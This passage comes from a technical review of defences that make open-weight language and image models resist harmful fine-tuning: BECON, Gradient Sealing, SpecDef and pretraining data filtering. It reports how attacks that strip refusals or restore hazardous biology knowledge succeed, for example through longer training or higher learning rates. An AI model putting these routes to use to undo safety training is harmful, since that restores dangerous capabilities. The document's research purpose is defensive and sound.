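BECON also does without ordinary rehearsal, but it tries to leave the attacker with almost no gradient to follow. Nguyen and colleagues developed it to address a weakness in condition-number theory. In the two-feature example, the attacker learned the weight on colour in a single step even though κ was 16, because the loss was steep in that direction. For any convex loss L with gradient g, one step of gradient descent satisfies

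L(θ − ηg) ≥ L(θ) − η‖g‖²

One step therefore lowers the attacker's loss by at most η‖g‖², whatever the condition number. If the gradient is large, a badly conditioned loss can still fall quickly. Nguyen and colleagues extend this to many steps and find that the attacker's loss is sure to stay high only if the condition number is large and the gradients remain small.

A small gradient alone would be ambiguous, since it could also mean that the model has nearly learned the harmful task. For a strongly convex loss with lowest value L*,

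L(θ) − L* ≤ ‖g‖² / (2σmin)

If the gradient has length 0.1 and the smallest curvature, σmin, is 1, the harmful loss is within 0.005 of its minimum. If σmin is 0.001, the gap can be as large as 5. Lowering σmin, which also raises the condition number, therefore means that harmful fine-tuning can plateau while the loss is still far above its minimum.

To build the plateau, BECON takes a trial step of fixed length ρ in the attacker's direction and penalises the resulting fall in harmful loss, which is about ρ‖g‖. It gives more weight to the examples whose loss changes most. For curvature, it splits each batch of harmful examples into groups of four and computes a gradient for each group. The smallest and largest squared lengths, s_min and s_max, stand in for the extreme curvatures. The complete objective is

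L_refuse + 5 × L_plateau + 0.1 × s_min − 0.1 × s_max

L_refuse trains the model to give safe answers to harmful requests. No loss term involves ordinary text, so BECON probably limits side effects mainly by training only a small LoRA add-on, which it merges into the weights before release.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the parts separately in a hosted setting, where 20% of the examples in a customer's data were harmful. They then asked the model 699 malicious questions and measured its harmful score, the share of answers that an automatic classifier flagged as harmful. With GSM8K as the customer's task, Llama-2-7B's harmful score was 23.9% after refusal training alone, 20.1% with the curvature terms, 10.4% with the plateau term and 3.7% with both.

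The plateau's benefit is less clear on other tasks. When the customer trained on AGNEWS, a set of news articles sorted by topic, the curvature terms alone lowered the score from 34.6% to 13.6%, and adding the plateau changed nothing. On the newer Qwen3-4B with GSM8K, the curvature terms did better alone (3.1%) than with the plateau (4.8%). The curvature terms also shrink some gradients directly, so these results don't isolate the effect of curvature. A direct adaptation of Zheng and colleagues' method to Llama-2-7B gave no protection in any of the three tasks.

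Nguyen and colleagues compared BECON with the base Llama-2-7B in the open-weight release setting. The last three rows show accuracy after harmless fine-tuning. In SST2, the model labels film-review sentences as positive or negative.

| Test | Unprotected | BECON |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.66% | 45.14% |
| ARC-Easy | 76.30% | 71.74% |
| HellaSwag | 58.96% | 55.26% |
| TruthfulQA | 38.94% | 42.54% |
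| SST2, after fine-tuning | 93.90% | 93.50% |
| AGNEWS, after fine-tuning | 84.10% | 88.47% |
| GSM8K, after fine-tuning | 18.17% | 15.97% |

The protection is probably not the main cause of the 4.4-point gain on AGNEWS. In the hosted experiments, where the comparison model had also learned to refuse, BECON's advantage on AGNEWS was only 1.4 points. The open-weight figures also come from a single training run.

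### What the loss buys against longer attacks

The harmful scores below come from attacks that fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B on only harmful data, using a LoRA add-on. Vaccine trains a model to tolerate shifts in its internal activations. Booster penalises the fall in loss on harmful data after one training step on that data, much like BECON's plateau term.

| Defence | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs | 100 epochs |
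|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6% | 50.6% | 54.5% | 54.9% |
| RepNoise | 13.0% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 55.8% |
| Vaccine | 1.6% | 8.3% | 30.0% | 59.4% |
| Booster | 1.4% | 2.6% | 24.3% | 51.9% |
| BECON | 1.0% | 3.4% | 27.5% | 52.5% |

After five epochs, BECON's model gave harmful answers to 1% of the malicious questions, and after 100 epochs to more than half. The model lost performance on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag for a defence that Nguyen and colleagues describe as slowing harmful fine-tuning without preventing it. They don't report how often an unprotected model gave harmful answers under these attacks, but the rates for all five defences ended between 52% and 59%, so little of their protection probably remained.

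An attacker can also weaken BECON's protection by raising the learning rate instead of training for longer. Raising it from 0.00001 to 0.00005 increased BECON's harmful score after five epochs from 1.0% to 34.3%. This fits the theory, in which progress per step depends on the learning rate as well as the gradient. The plateau is also limited, because BECON flattens the loss only near the released weights and larger steps soon leave that region.

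Full-parameter attacks with 100 harmful examples raised the score to at most 5.9%, but they lasted only about 35 updates at the usual batch size of 16.

Booster resisted harmful fine-tuning better than BECON at every training length except the shortest, but by at most 3.2 points. BECON resisted better at five of the six learning rates. RepNoise's apparent lead at 20 epochs was mostly luck, since its three training runs scored 15.7%, 44.4% and 36.9%, while BECON's stayed between 24.6% and 27.5%. A publisher who trains one RepNoise model could get much weaker protection than a good published run suggests.

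These results compare defences on the same model under the same attack, but Nguyen and colleagues report general benchmarks only for BECON, so the results can't show which defence offers the most resistance for a given loss in performance. TAR's 12.6-point drop on MMLU subjects and BECON's half-point drop aren't comparable either, because TAR removed knowledge from a stronger model, while BECON only protected refusals.

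BECON can also help withhold knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues added its terms to an existing unlearning method on Zephyr-7B, another open model, and used Wikipedia text for rehearsal. After relearning from 60 hazardous examples, the model answered about 36% of the WMDP biology questions correctly, compared with 63% without BECON's terms. They report no general benchmarks for this experiment, so the effect of the added resistance on general performance is unknown.

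### Setting the acceptable loss first

Researchers can compare defences by holding each to the same minimum level of general ability and then measuring resistance. In the main experiments of *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) adjusted every defended model until it kept at least 95% of the starting model's score on a general test, which they call utility.

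The Gradient Sealing method works on gates, units inside the network that control how much of a signal passes through. A gate's input u goes through a smooth function called SiLU, whose slope multiplies any gradient flowing back through the gate. The slope is 0.5 at u = 0 but only about −0.05 at u = −4, so pushing u far enough below zero weakens the signal that would train the gate.

The method first fine-tunes a copy of the model on data from the withheld domain and records which gates' inputs rise. It selects 5% of the gates in each of a few strongly affected layers, then discards the copy. It then trains the original model with three goals: suppressing withheld answers, pushing the selected gates below a threshold on withheld data, and rehearsing ordinary data. This training can update all the weights, but it applies the threshold goal only to the selected gates, which is meant to limit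 the harm to other tasks.

Kemou Li and colleagues attacked protected and unprotected versions of Zephyr-7B by training them on hazardous text for up to 150 steps. After 125 steps, the unprotected model scored 65.4% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 35.7% for RepNoise and 34.1% for Gradient Sealing. On the cybersecurity questions, the scores were 43.8%, 35.0% and 30.2% respectively. The two defences differed by less than one standard error on biology and by about three on cybersecurity. Both met the 95% floor on MMLU, so each gave considerable resistance to short attacks with limited loss of performance.

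The second test used TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors. The starting models had never seen 20 of these authors, and the attacker tried to teach the models 200 facts about them. The defender had different facts about the same authors. Extraction strength measures how much of each answer, counting back from the end, the model predicts without error. The table gives the attacker's best result among versions that kept at least 90% of the starting utility.

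| Model | No defence | RepNoise | Gradient Sealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.1% | 53.2% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 50.8% | 40.5% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.7% | 86.9% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 6.8% | 6.8% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 66.1% | 63.7% | 59.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.4% |

Gradient Sealing made little difference on the Qwen models. On the 3B Llama model, extraction after five epochs was 19.9% with the defence and 19.4% without it, so the model learned the facts about equally well either way. The defence looks nearly perfect there because the protected model must have fallen below the 90% limit while learning them. As with SEAM, the attacker ended up with a less useful model.

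On the 8B Llama model, the attacker's best usable version was better with the defence than without it. A likely reason is that the protected model kept its utility for longer under attack, which left the attacker with more usable versions to choose from. Gradient Sealing probably didn't make the facts easier to learn, since extraction after five epochs was slightly lower with it.

Rehearsal was essential for preserving utility. Without it, the protected Qwen3.5-2B's extraction strength was zero before the attack and stayed below 1% after it, but its utility was also zero. With rehearsal, utility before the attack was 70.2, about the same as the unprotected model's 69.9.

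But part of this utility score comes from questions about authors whose facts were in the retain set, so it may understate how much ability the model lost. On unrelated economics text, the protected model's loss was 2.541, compared with 2.473 for the unprotected one. This raises perplexity by about 7%, from 11.9 to 12.7. For the two smaller Llama models, the increase was only 1–2%.

Two epochs of fine-tuning on economics nearly closed these gaps, bringing each protected model's loss to within 0.005 of its unprotected counterpart's. The two models in each of the three pairs also ended within half a point of each other in accuracy on economics questions. When Kemou Li and colleagues then attacked the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, extraction reached 5.1% with protection and 6.5% without. The defence had survived harmless training, though its advantage was small to begin with.

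### Knowledge, reasoning or fluency?

TAR's protection made the model worse even at topics with no obvious connection to the hazard. The model's MMLU score fell by 7.5 to 12.6 points, and that score already excludes related subjects. Losses may have been even larger in nearby subjects, such as school biology after protection against biological weapons, but checking this would require separate scores for those subjects before and after protection.

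There is less evidence that protected models lose reasoning ability in particular. BECON's model did worse than the base model on GSM8K's mathematics problems after fine-tuning, but a model with only refusal training did even worse. ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, where BECON lost the most, mainly require simple science knowledge and a sense of what plausibly happens next. BECON's score barely changed on MMLU, which includes harder questions.

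The test format might explain this pattern. In the LM Evaluation Harness, a common testing program that Wang and colleagues use, the model usually answers MMLU questions by choosing a letter. On ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, the program compares the probabilities the model gives to the full text of each answer. If Nguyen and colleagues scored their benchmarks this way, protection that broadly disturbs text probabilities could lower the ARC-Easy and HellaSwag scores even if the model's knowledge stayed the same. The higher perplexity after Gradient Sealing and the lower conversation scores after TAR also fit a loss of fluency.

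Running ARC-Easy again with lettered answers would help distinguish these explanations. If BECON's 4.6-point drop disappeared, the model would probably still know the science, and a little more training on ordinary text might recover most of the loss. If the drop remained, the protection would more likely have damaged the knowledge itself.

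## Can a model keep the same outputs and still resist training?

TAR, RepNoise and BECON all change a model's outputs, so they can make it worse at ordinary tasks. SpecDef, short for "spectral deformation", changes the weights but leaves the outputs almost the same. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues developed it from an earlier workshop paper and described it in February 2026 in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. SpecDef needs no rehearsal, no simulated attacker and no examples of the harmful task. But it hinders harmless fine-tuning as well as harmful fine-tuning, and the protected model seems to break when users compress it.

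### Two weights with the same product

A network can compute the same function with very different weights. For example, a network with two weights, *a* and *b*, could turn an input *x* into the output *abx*. If a fine-tuner wants an output of 2 for an input of 1, the squared-error loss is ½(*ab* − 2)². The table compares two versions of this network.

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Weights *a* and *b* | 1 and 1 | 100 and 0.01 |
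| Output for *x* = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient for *a* | −1 | −0.01 |
| Gradient for *b* | −1 | −100 |
| Curvature along *a* | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Curvature along *b* | 1 | 10,000 |
| Output after one step at learning rate 0.1 | 1.21 | about 1,001 |

The two versions give the same output for every input, so they would score the same on any benchmark. They train differently because each weight's gradient contains the other weight as a factor. One step moves the original closer to the target but moves the rescaled version far past it. Gradient descent becomes unstable once the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the largest curvature. That limit is 2 for the original and 0.0002 for the rescaled version.

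Most people fine-tune with Adam, which at first moves every weight by about the learning rate, regardless of the size of its gradient. The problem remains with Adam, because at a learning rate of 0.01, its first step changes the original model's output by 0.02 and the rescaled version's by 1.

In this example, the rescaled network can still reach the target in a single step if the learning rate is lowered to 0.0001. But a real network has other weights that also need to change, and a low rate slows them down. For a weight with a curvature of 1, closing 90% of the gap to its best value takes 22 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 and about 23,000 steps at 0.0001. At even lower rates, rounding can erase the updates. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 changes nothing.

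Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) give the general rule in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. If a publisher multiplies one block of weights by α and divides another by α without changing the outputs, plain gradient descent acts as it would on the original weights with the first block's learning rate divided by α² and the second's multiplied by α².

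They also rescaled the query and key matrices of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters. The product of these matrices determines how much each word draws on the others. With α = 1/24, the model needed 225 updates instead of 125 to reach 60% accuracy on the biology questions it was training on. After 293 updates, its accuracy on other biology questions was 42.7%, compared with 60.0% without the rescaling.

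### How SpecDef raises the curvature

SpecDef does something similar to selected weight matrices inside a large network. It uses the singular value decomposition, θ = UΣVᵀ, which splits a matrix θ into a rotation Vᵀ, a stretch Σ and another rotation U. The singular values are the stretch factors. The procedure has three steps:

1. Select a few matrices. The main language-model experiments used five, chosen at random from types that had worked well.
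2. Multiply the 25 largest singular values of each matrix by a large number α. This turns Σ into a new stretch Σ′ and θ into θ′ = UΣ′Vᵀ.
3. Insert a new layer, C = UΣΣ′⁻¹Uᵀ, directly after θ′. It shrinks the stretched directions by the same factor.

Since UᵀU is the identity matrix, the two layers together give

Cθ′ = UΣΣ′⁻¹UᵀUΣ′Vᵀ = UΣVᵀ = θ

The new layer is needed because most networks apply a nonlinear function between their existing layers. That function would usually keep a later layer from cancelling the stretch exactly.

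The inserted layer resembles *b* in the small example. It has small weights in the stretched directions and receives a very large signal, so a slight change to it has a huge effect on the output. More formally, parts of the loss's Hessian H are products of three matrices with θ′ in the middle. If A and B are the outer two, the largest singular value of H satisfies

σ₁(H) ≥ σ(A) × σ₁(θ′) × σ(B) × cos φ₁ × cos φ₂

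Here σ(A) and σ(B) are singular values of the outer matrices, and the angles φ₁ and φ₂ measure how closely the directions of the three matrices align. Unless those directions are perpendicular, a publisher can make the curvature arbitrarily large by enlarging θ′.

The publisher can choose α by finding the lowest learning rate at which the model still learns and using its reciprocal. Many language models learn nothing at learning rates below 0.000001, which suggests an α of one million, although much smaller values often worked. The whole procedure runs once and takes less than 15 seconds for ten layers of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters.

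### What the released model keeps

The table shows how SpecDef changed benchmark scores, in points. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to.

| α | MMLU | WinoGrande | ARC | HellaSwag | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | +0.1 | 0.0 | +1.0 | +0.3 | −0.01 |
| 100,000 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.0 | −0.01 |
| 1 billion | +0.1 | −1.0 | +1.0 | 0.0 | −0.02 |

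No score moved by more than a point, and the changes show no clear trend as α rises by a factor of a million. They probably come from rounding and test noise. The algebra also makes the evidence of retention stronger than benchmarks alone would, because it applies to every input. A loss on a few untested subjects is therefore much less likely than with TAR or BECON.

Because SpecDef leaves a model's outputs unchanged, it also doesn't remove harmful knowledge. If a model can already explain how to make a poison, the protected version can too. A publisher first has to remove the knowledge or train the model to refuse, then use SpecDef to make that change harder to undo. The figures in the table don't include any performance lost in that first step.

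The inserted layers also take up memory and computing time. In Llama-3.1-8B, the layer that compensates for one matrix would have between 1 million and 206 million parameters, depending on the matrix. Adding five of the largest would make the model about 13% bigger. Altering nearly every layer of SmolLM2, a small model, increased it from 360 million to 876 million parameters.

### Resistance through collapse

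The main test on Llama-3.1-8B started from a version that had unlearned hazardous biology. The attack trained all its weights on 1,020 WMDP questions for up to 510 steps, at five learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.00003. Without SpecDef, the model passed 60% accuracy on other questions after 26 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With SpecDef at α = 10,000, its perplexity at least doubled in every run, usually by the first check, at step ten, and its average accuracy stayed below the 25% expected from guessing.

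As in SEAM, the attacker ends up with a broken model. In the experiments, this counts as successful resistance, and each run stops once perplexity has doubled.

The multiplier, α, has to be large enough for the attack. When the attacker trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmful questions and answers, some runs didn't collapse at α = 10,000, but all of them did at α = 1 million. The attacker also used LoRA to train GPT-OSS-20B on the same kind of data. Without protection, the model gave harmful answers to 60% of test questions after 193 to 580 steps. Setting α to 1,000 in five layers didn't reliably stop the attack, but setting it to 10,000 made every run collapse within ten steps. Attacks using three optimizers designed to correct for curvature also failed when α was large enough.

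The experiments on Stable Diffusion v1.4 varied both α and the number of altered layers. The attacker used LoRA to restore nudity to a version that had lost the ability to draw it. Without protection, a detector found nudity in 119 of about 200 pictures after the attack, and with IMMA in 62. These are the counts with SpecDef:

| Layers altered | α = 100 | α = 1,000 | α = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
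| 1 | 117 | 124 | 103 |
| 5 | 123 | 80 | 83 |
| 25 | 109 | 53 | 0 |
| All 48 | 123 | 0 | 0 |

A publisher who changes the model too little gets almost no protection. The zeros for nudity are also hard to interpret, because a ruined picture contains no nudity either. In a related test, where the attacker tried to restore Van Gogh's style, many of the protected model's pictures came out completely black.

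In the style test, SpecDef with α = 10,000 gave strong protection at the attacker's usual learning rate of 0.0001, but almost none at 0.000001. Raising α to 1 million restored protection at the lower rate. This fits the two-weight example, where a rate suited to the steep direction worked well. The attacks on Llama-3.1-8B used no rates below 0.000001 because unprotected models didn't learn at those rates within 510 steps, though a protected model might behave differently.

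The paper also proves that a knowledgeable attacker can restore fast training using an amount of work that grows linearly with the size of the model. It therefore recommends the approach for settings without determined attackers, such as preventing people from removing a model's safeguards by accident.

### What harmless users lose

Accidental removal happens when fine-tuning a model for an innocent purpose weakens its refusals. SpecDef prevents this mainly by blocking the fine-tuning itself. It enlarges singular values in the model's weights, which impedes training on harmless data as well as harmful data, and the SpecDef paper lists this as a limitation. An earlier workshop paper by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, presented the same property as the goal, describing a lock that stops training on "any downstream task".

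In a small experiment on a harmless task, a network had to separate 200 points on two intertwined spirals. After SpecDef, the best learning rate for Adam fell from 0.01 to 0.0000001, and accuracy after 1,000 passes through the data fell from 80.6% to 64.8%. Guessing would give 50%, so the network lost about half of its margin above guessing, even with the learning rate retuned. Its hidden layers had only eight units, so the drop in accuracy may not be the same size in large models.

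Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, tested a different blanket defence on language models. They train only 70% of a model's weights during pretraining and keep secret which ones. Anyone who later fine-tunes all the weights disturbs the untrained ones too. On a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the defence lowered accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning from 83.1% to 76.0% on film-review sentiment, and from 79.4% to 63.8% on QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question. Both tasks have two possible answers, so the drop on QNLI is more than half of the model's original margin above guessing. BECON, which targets only harmful data, changed accuracy after harmless fine-tuning by much less.

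For an image classifier, SpecDef would block the forms of fine-tuning that take more compute, but not linear probing, which takes the least. SpecDef leaves the features that reach the output layer unchanged, so a new output layer trains just as quickly as before. The leaf project could go ahead if it needed only a new output layer, but so could the stalker who wants to guess countries.

Users who compress models face a separate problem. Many people need quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, to run a model on a laptop. Using 4 bits instead of 16 reduces Llama-3.1-8B from about 16 gigabytes to 4. SpecDef's developers tried quantization as a possible attack and report that it immediately destroyed the model's numerical stability.

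For example, suppose a layer passes two features through unchanged, so its matrix is diag(1, 1). SpecDef with α = 10,000 could replace it with diag(10,000, 1) followed by diag(0.0001, 1). An 8-bit format with one scale per matrix can represent only multiples of about 1/127 of the largest entry. Those multiples are about 79 apart in the first matrix and about 0.008 apart in the second, so the 1 in the first and the 0.0001 in the second both round to zero. Each matrix now deletes one feature, so neither feature gets through. Practical methods use separate scales for small groups of weights, which would prevent the failure in this example. In a real matrix, though, the stretched directions are spread over most of the entries.

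So the benchmark table is misleading for someone who needs the compressed version, because the model they can run may not work at all. The publisher can't easily fix this by also releasing an unprotected compressed model, since attackers could fine-tune that one instead.

Some publishers may accept these drawbacks. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, suggest that worries about unauthorised changes can sometimes outweigh the benefits of letting users modify a model. This is most plausible for a model that people mainly run unmodified. For other models, a lock against all fine-tuning could stop a plant scientist with little machine-learning experience from adapting the model, while a skilled attacker gets past it.

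### Could the protection be selective?

The SpecDef paper suggests tying particular singular values to particular kinds of data, so that only harmful training runs into the high curvature. In the two-weight example with *a* = 100, the curvature along *b* is (100*s*)², where *s* is the strength of the data's signal in the stretched direction, so *s* would have to be large for harmful data and small for harmless data.

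Suppose this direction responds to landscape colour. Photographs labelled by country might have *s* = 1, which gives a curvature of 10,000. If leaf photographs had *s* = 0.01, their curvature would be 1, and the leaf project would be unaffected. At *s* = 0.1 it would be 100, and the project might need a learning rate a hundred times lower. Diseased leaves often change colour, so some overlap is likely. As in the linear setting, the publisher can separate the two tasks only as far as their data differ. Rosati and colleagues cite their own follow-up on controlling curvature for specific data.

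*Gradient Immunity* (2026) tries to block updates from harmful examples while allowing updates from safe ones. It adds a protective adapter and a layer that cubes its input. The idea seems to be that *x*³ has a slope of zero at *x* = 0, so an example that the adapter maps to zero sends back no gradient. After further training on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, the model could still separate safe examples from harmful ones. But that test kept the adapter frozen and updated only the last five layers, so it covers only a limited form of harmless fine-tuning. The protection also fails if harmful examples get past the block.

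Protection could also depend on who is training. Wang and colleagues give trusted users the list of trained weights, which recovers part of the lost accuracy. Choi's *Secret Coordinates* studies changes that preserve a model's outputs and that only the holder of a key can easily work around. The paper includes a proof for certain edits to a two-layer linear model. A key would let the leaf project fine-tune normally if the publisher knew about the project and trusted it, but the key could leak, as Llama's weights did.

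## Does protection built in during pretraining cost less?

The defences described so far start from a finished model. A publisher who trains a model from scratch can instead filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data. In the best-known test of this approach, the filtered model lost little or nothing on general benchmarks and resisted harmful fine-tuning much better than models with protection added after training. But the publisher has to pay for a full training run, and the filter also removes a lot of harmless text.

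### What the attacker has to supply

Protection added to a finished model often leaves much of the underlying knowledge in the weights, so an attacker may need only a few dozen examples to uncover a suppressed ability. If the model has never read about a subject such as virology, the attacker's data has to teach it the facts, which takes a lot of text.

The attacker still has an advantage over someone who starts from random weights, because the filtered model has already learned English, general science and how to answer questions. On the measure Henderson and colleagues proposed, filtering reduces the gain from using the published weights but doesn't eliminate it.

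### Deep Ignorance and its unfiltered twin

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters and filtered out text related to biological weapons. Each model read 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion more in an annealing phase, a final stage with a larger share of scientific papers and instructions. The filter has two stages:

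1. **Blocklist.** A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous biology, which gave a list of 6,178 terms. The filter flags any document that contains at least two of them.
2. **Classifier.** A small language model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, reads the flagged documents and removes those that score above a threshold.

The "strong filter" skips the classifier and removes every flagged document, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The "weak filter" treats the pretraining data the same way but uses the classifier on the annealing data, removing 4.96% of those documents. Running both filtering stages on all the data would add only 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

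The comparison model has the same architecture and number of training tokens but was trained on unfiltered data. The table gives accuracy before any attack. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

| Test | Unfiltered twin | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44.92% | 43.21% | 44.82% |
| PIQA | 76.44% | 75.73% | 76.88% |
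| HellaSwag | 55.75% | 55.90% | 55.78% |
| LAMBADA | 47.08% | 47.29% | 54.05% |
| WMDP biology, choosing a letter | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| WMDP biology, scoring each answer's text | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |

Random guessing would score 25% on either version of WMDP, but always picking the longest option scores 46% on the full test. The first version leaves out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone.

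The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, or about 9% of the unfiltered twin's margin above guessing, and the weak filter barely lowered it. TAR's protection removed 17–30% of its starting model's margin, although that model was stronger and TAR's scores left out subjects related to the hazard. The weakly filtered model averaged 1.8 points higher than the twin on the four general tests, almost entirely because of LAMBADA. Elsewhere in the paper, the unfiltered model scores 51.87% on LAMBADA, so much of the gain may be noise.

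O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by training them on 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology papers for 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two H200 graphics processors. The filtered models resisted for more than ten times as long as existing defences applied after pretraining. One of those defences, circuit breaking, redirects a finished model's activations on harmful text. Like filtering, it had little effect on general benchmarks, so the main difference was how long the protection lasted. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

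O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a large attack, since anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect data to be harder to obtain, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. The test conditions also favoured the filter, because its blocklist came from the same collection of papers that supplied the attack text and some of the test questions. The filter might miss more of a hazard that the collection covers poorly.

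### What the twin controls for

Unlike the protective training of ResNet18, filtering adds no second round of training that could itself lower accuracy. The two models are otherwise trained the same way, so any difference between them comes from the data or from chance.

The data differ in more than one way, though. To train the models on the same number of tokens, other text has to replace the documents a filter removes. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* trained on some of their remaining text twice. During annealing, the weak filter also added documents that contained blocklist terms but had passed the classifier, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. The difference between the twins therefore combines the loss of hazardous documents, the loss of harmless ones and the benefit of whatever replaced them.

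That benefit can hide a loss. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) removed biology articles from Wikipedia and trained for the same number of steps on the rest. The filtered models predicted text on culture, geography and history better than the unfiltered one because they had spent more of their training on those subjects. It would help to add a second control model, trained with the same number of randomly chosen documents removed and the same kind of replacements added.

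Repeating a run means pretraining another model, so chance is harder to rule out than with a small classifier. The drop in MMLU score with the strong filter is nearly three unpaired standard errors, but the standard error doesn't include variation between training runs.

### Harmless text that the filter removes

On a labelled test set, the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. That share is probably much lower in real pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model with a laxer filter, which removed a flagged document only if a classifier gave it a score of at least 0.5. This filter removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, compared with 8.42% for the blocklist alone, so the classifier rated about nine in ten of the documents the blocklist removed as probably harmless.

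The weak filter removed some documents whose loss would hardly matter, such as an article about a basketball tournament cancelled because of COVID-19, a news story about oil prices and a programmer's question about disguising C# code. But it also removed papers on Crohn's disease and hepatitis B, and losing many papers like these could make the model less useful for medicine.

A publisher can look for this kind of loss by testing the subjects closest to the hazard. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested a filter for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models on the same number of examples, varied the filter's threshold, and plotted accuracy on hazardous questions against several measures of harmless ability. Filtering too aggressively reduced performance most in ordinary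 chemistry and biology, so they used those subjects to choose between filters.

At the threshold Chen and colleagues selected, the filter reduced accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, which removed a third of the model's margin above guessing. None of the scores on harmless material dropped significantly. The researchers didn't test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost accuracy.

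They also found that a classifier's accuracy can be a poor guide to how well it works as a filter. A prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorted synthetic test documents most accurately. But when they added it as a second filtering stage, the resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than the model trained on unfiltered data.

Average loss on ordinary text can miss damage to a neighbouring subject. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and measured general loss only on documents that passed their filter. This test excluded harmless documents that the filter wrongly removed, so the researchers tested biology separately. In one run on a small model, a poor choice of optimizer settings raised the loss on biology abstracts by 25.6, making the model's predictions worse than random guessing. General loss was still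 0.01 lower than the unfiltered model's.

A more direct test would be to set aside a sample of the removed documents, have biologists pick out the harmless ones, and compare the twin models' loss on those documents in each subject.

Filtering smaller pieces of text also reduces the damage. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual medical tokens instead of whole documents, so an article on farming can lose a sentence about vaccines and keep the rest. They trained models with 521 million parameters at many filter settings, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced the models' ability in biology less than document filtering did.

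Rathi and Radford also found a side effect of document filtering that knowledge tests would not detect. They trained their largest models (1.8 billion parameters) to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model with document filtering refused harmless general questions almost as often as medical ones, while the models with token filtering distinguished between the two.

### Confining the knowledge to removable parameters

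Instead of deleting hazardous text, a publisher can train on it in a way that stores what the model learns in a few chosen parameters, then delete those parameters before release. Shilov and colleagues call their version Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. It treats the training data in three ways:

- **Text labelled as hazardous** updates only the chosen parameters.
- **Text labelled as harmless** passes through the model with the chosen parameters set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
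- **Unlabelled text** trains the whole model as usual.

The method is meant to tolerate labelling mistakes. Once the chosen parameters have begun to specialise in the hazardous subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly updates those parameters too. In a test with English and Spanish stories, where Spanish was the subject to remove, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the chosen parameters were deleted, its Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on about one million Spanish tokens.

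The main experiment used a model with 254 million parameters and English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. SGTM reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each block. Shilov and colleagues plotted biology loss against general loss throughout training and compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

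At any given level of general performance, SGTM's model was worse at biology than either filtered model, as intended. It also kept more knowledge of related sciences than the strictly filtered model, though less than the weakly filtered one. But an unfiltered model could reach the same general loss with about 5% less computation than SGTM.

The SGTM model and the model trained with the strict filter each needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn biology to the unfiltered model's level. The model trained with the weak filter needed 85 million, and a model that had unlearned biology with RMU needed 13 million. The unfiltered model was trained on about 137 million tokens of biology (3.7% of 3.7 billion), so an attacker had to supply about two-thirds as much to reverse SGTM. Part of SGTM's resistance may reflect its slightly weaker general performance.

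### Larger models and stronger suppression

Rathi and Radford found that filtering reduced medical ability more in larger models. With token filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Biology scores fell slightly, and scores in other subjects didn't noticeably change. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made models of up to three billion parameters worse at viral proteins but not at others, and the effect was stronger in larger models.

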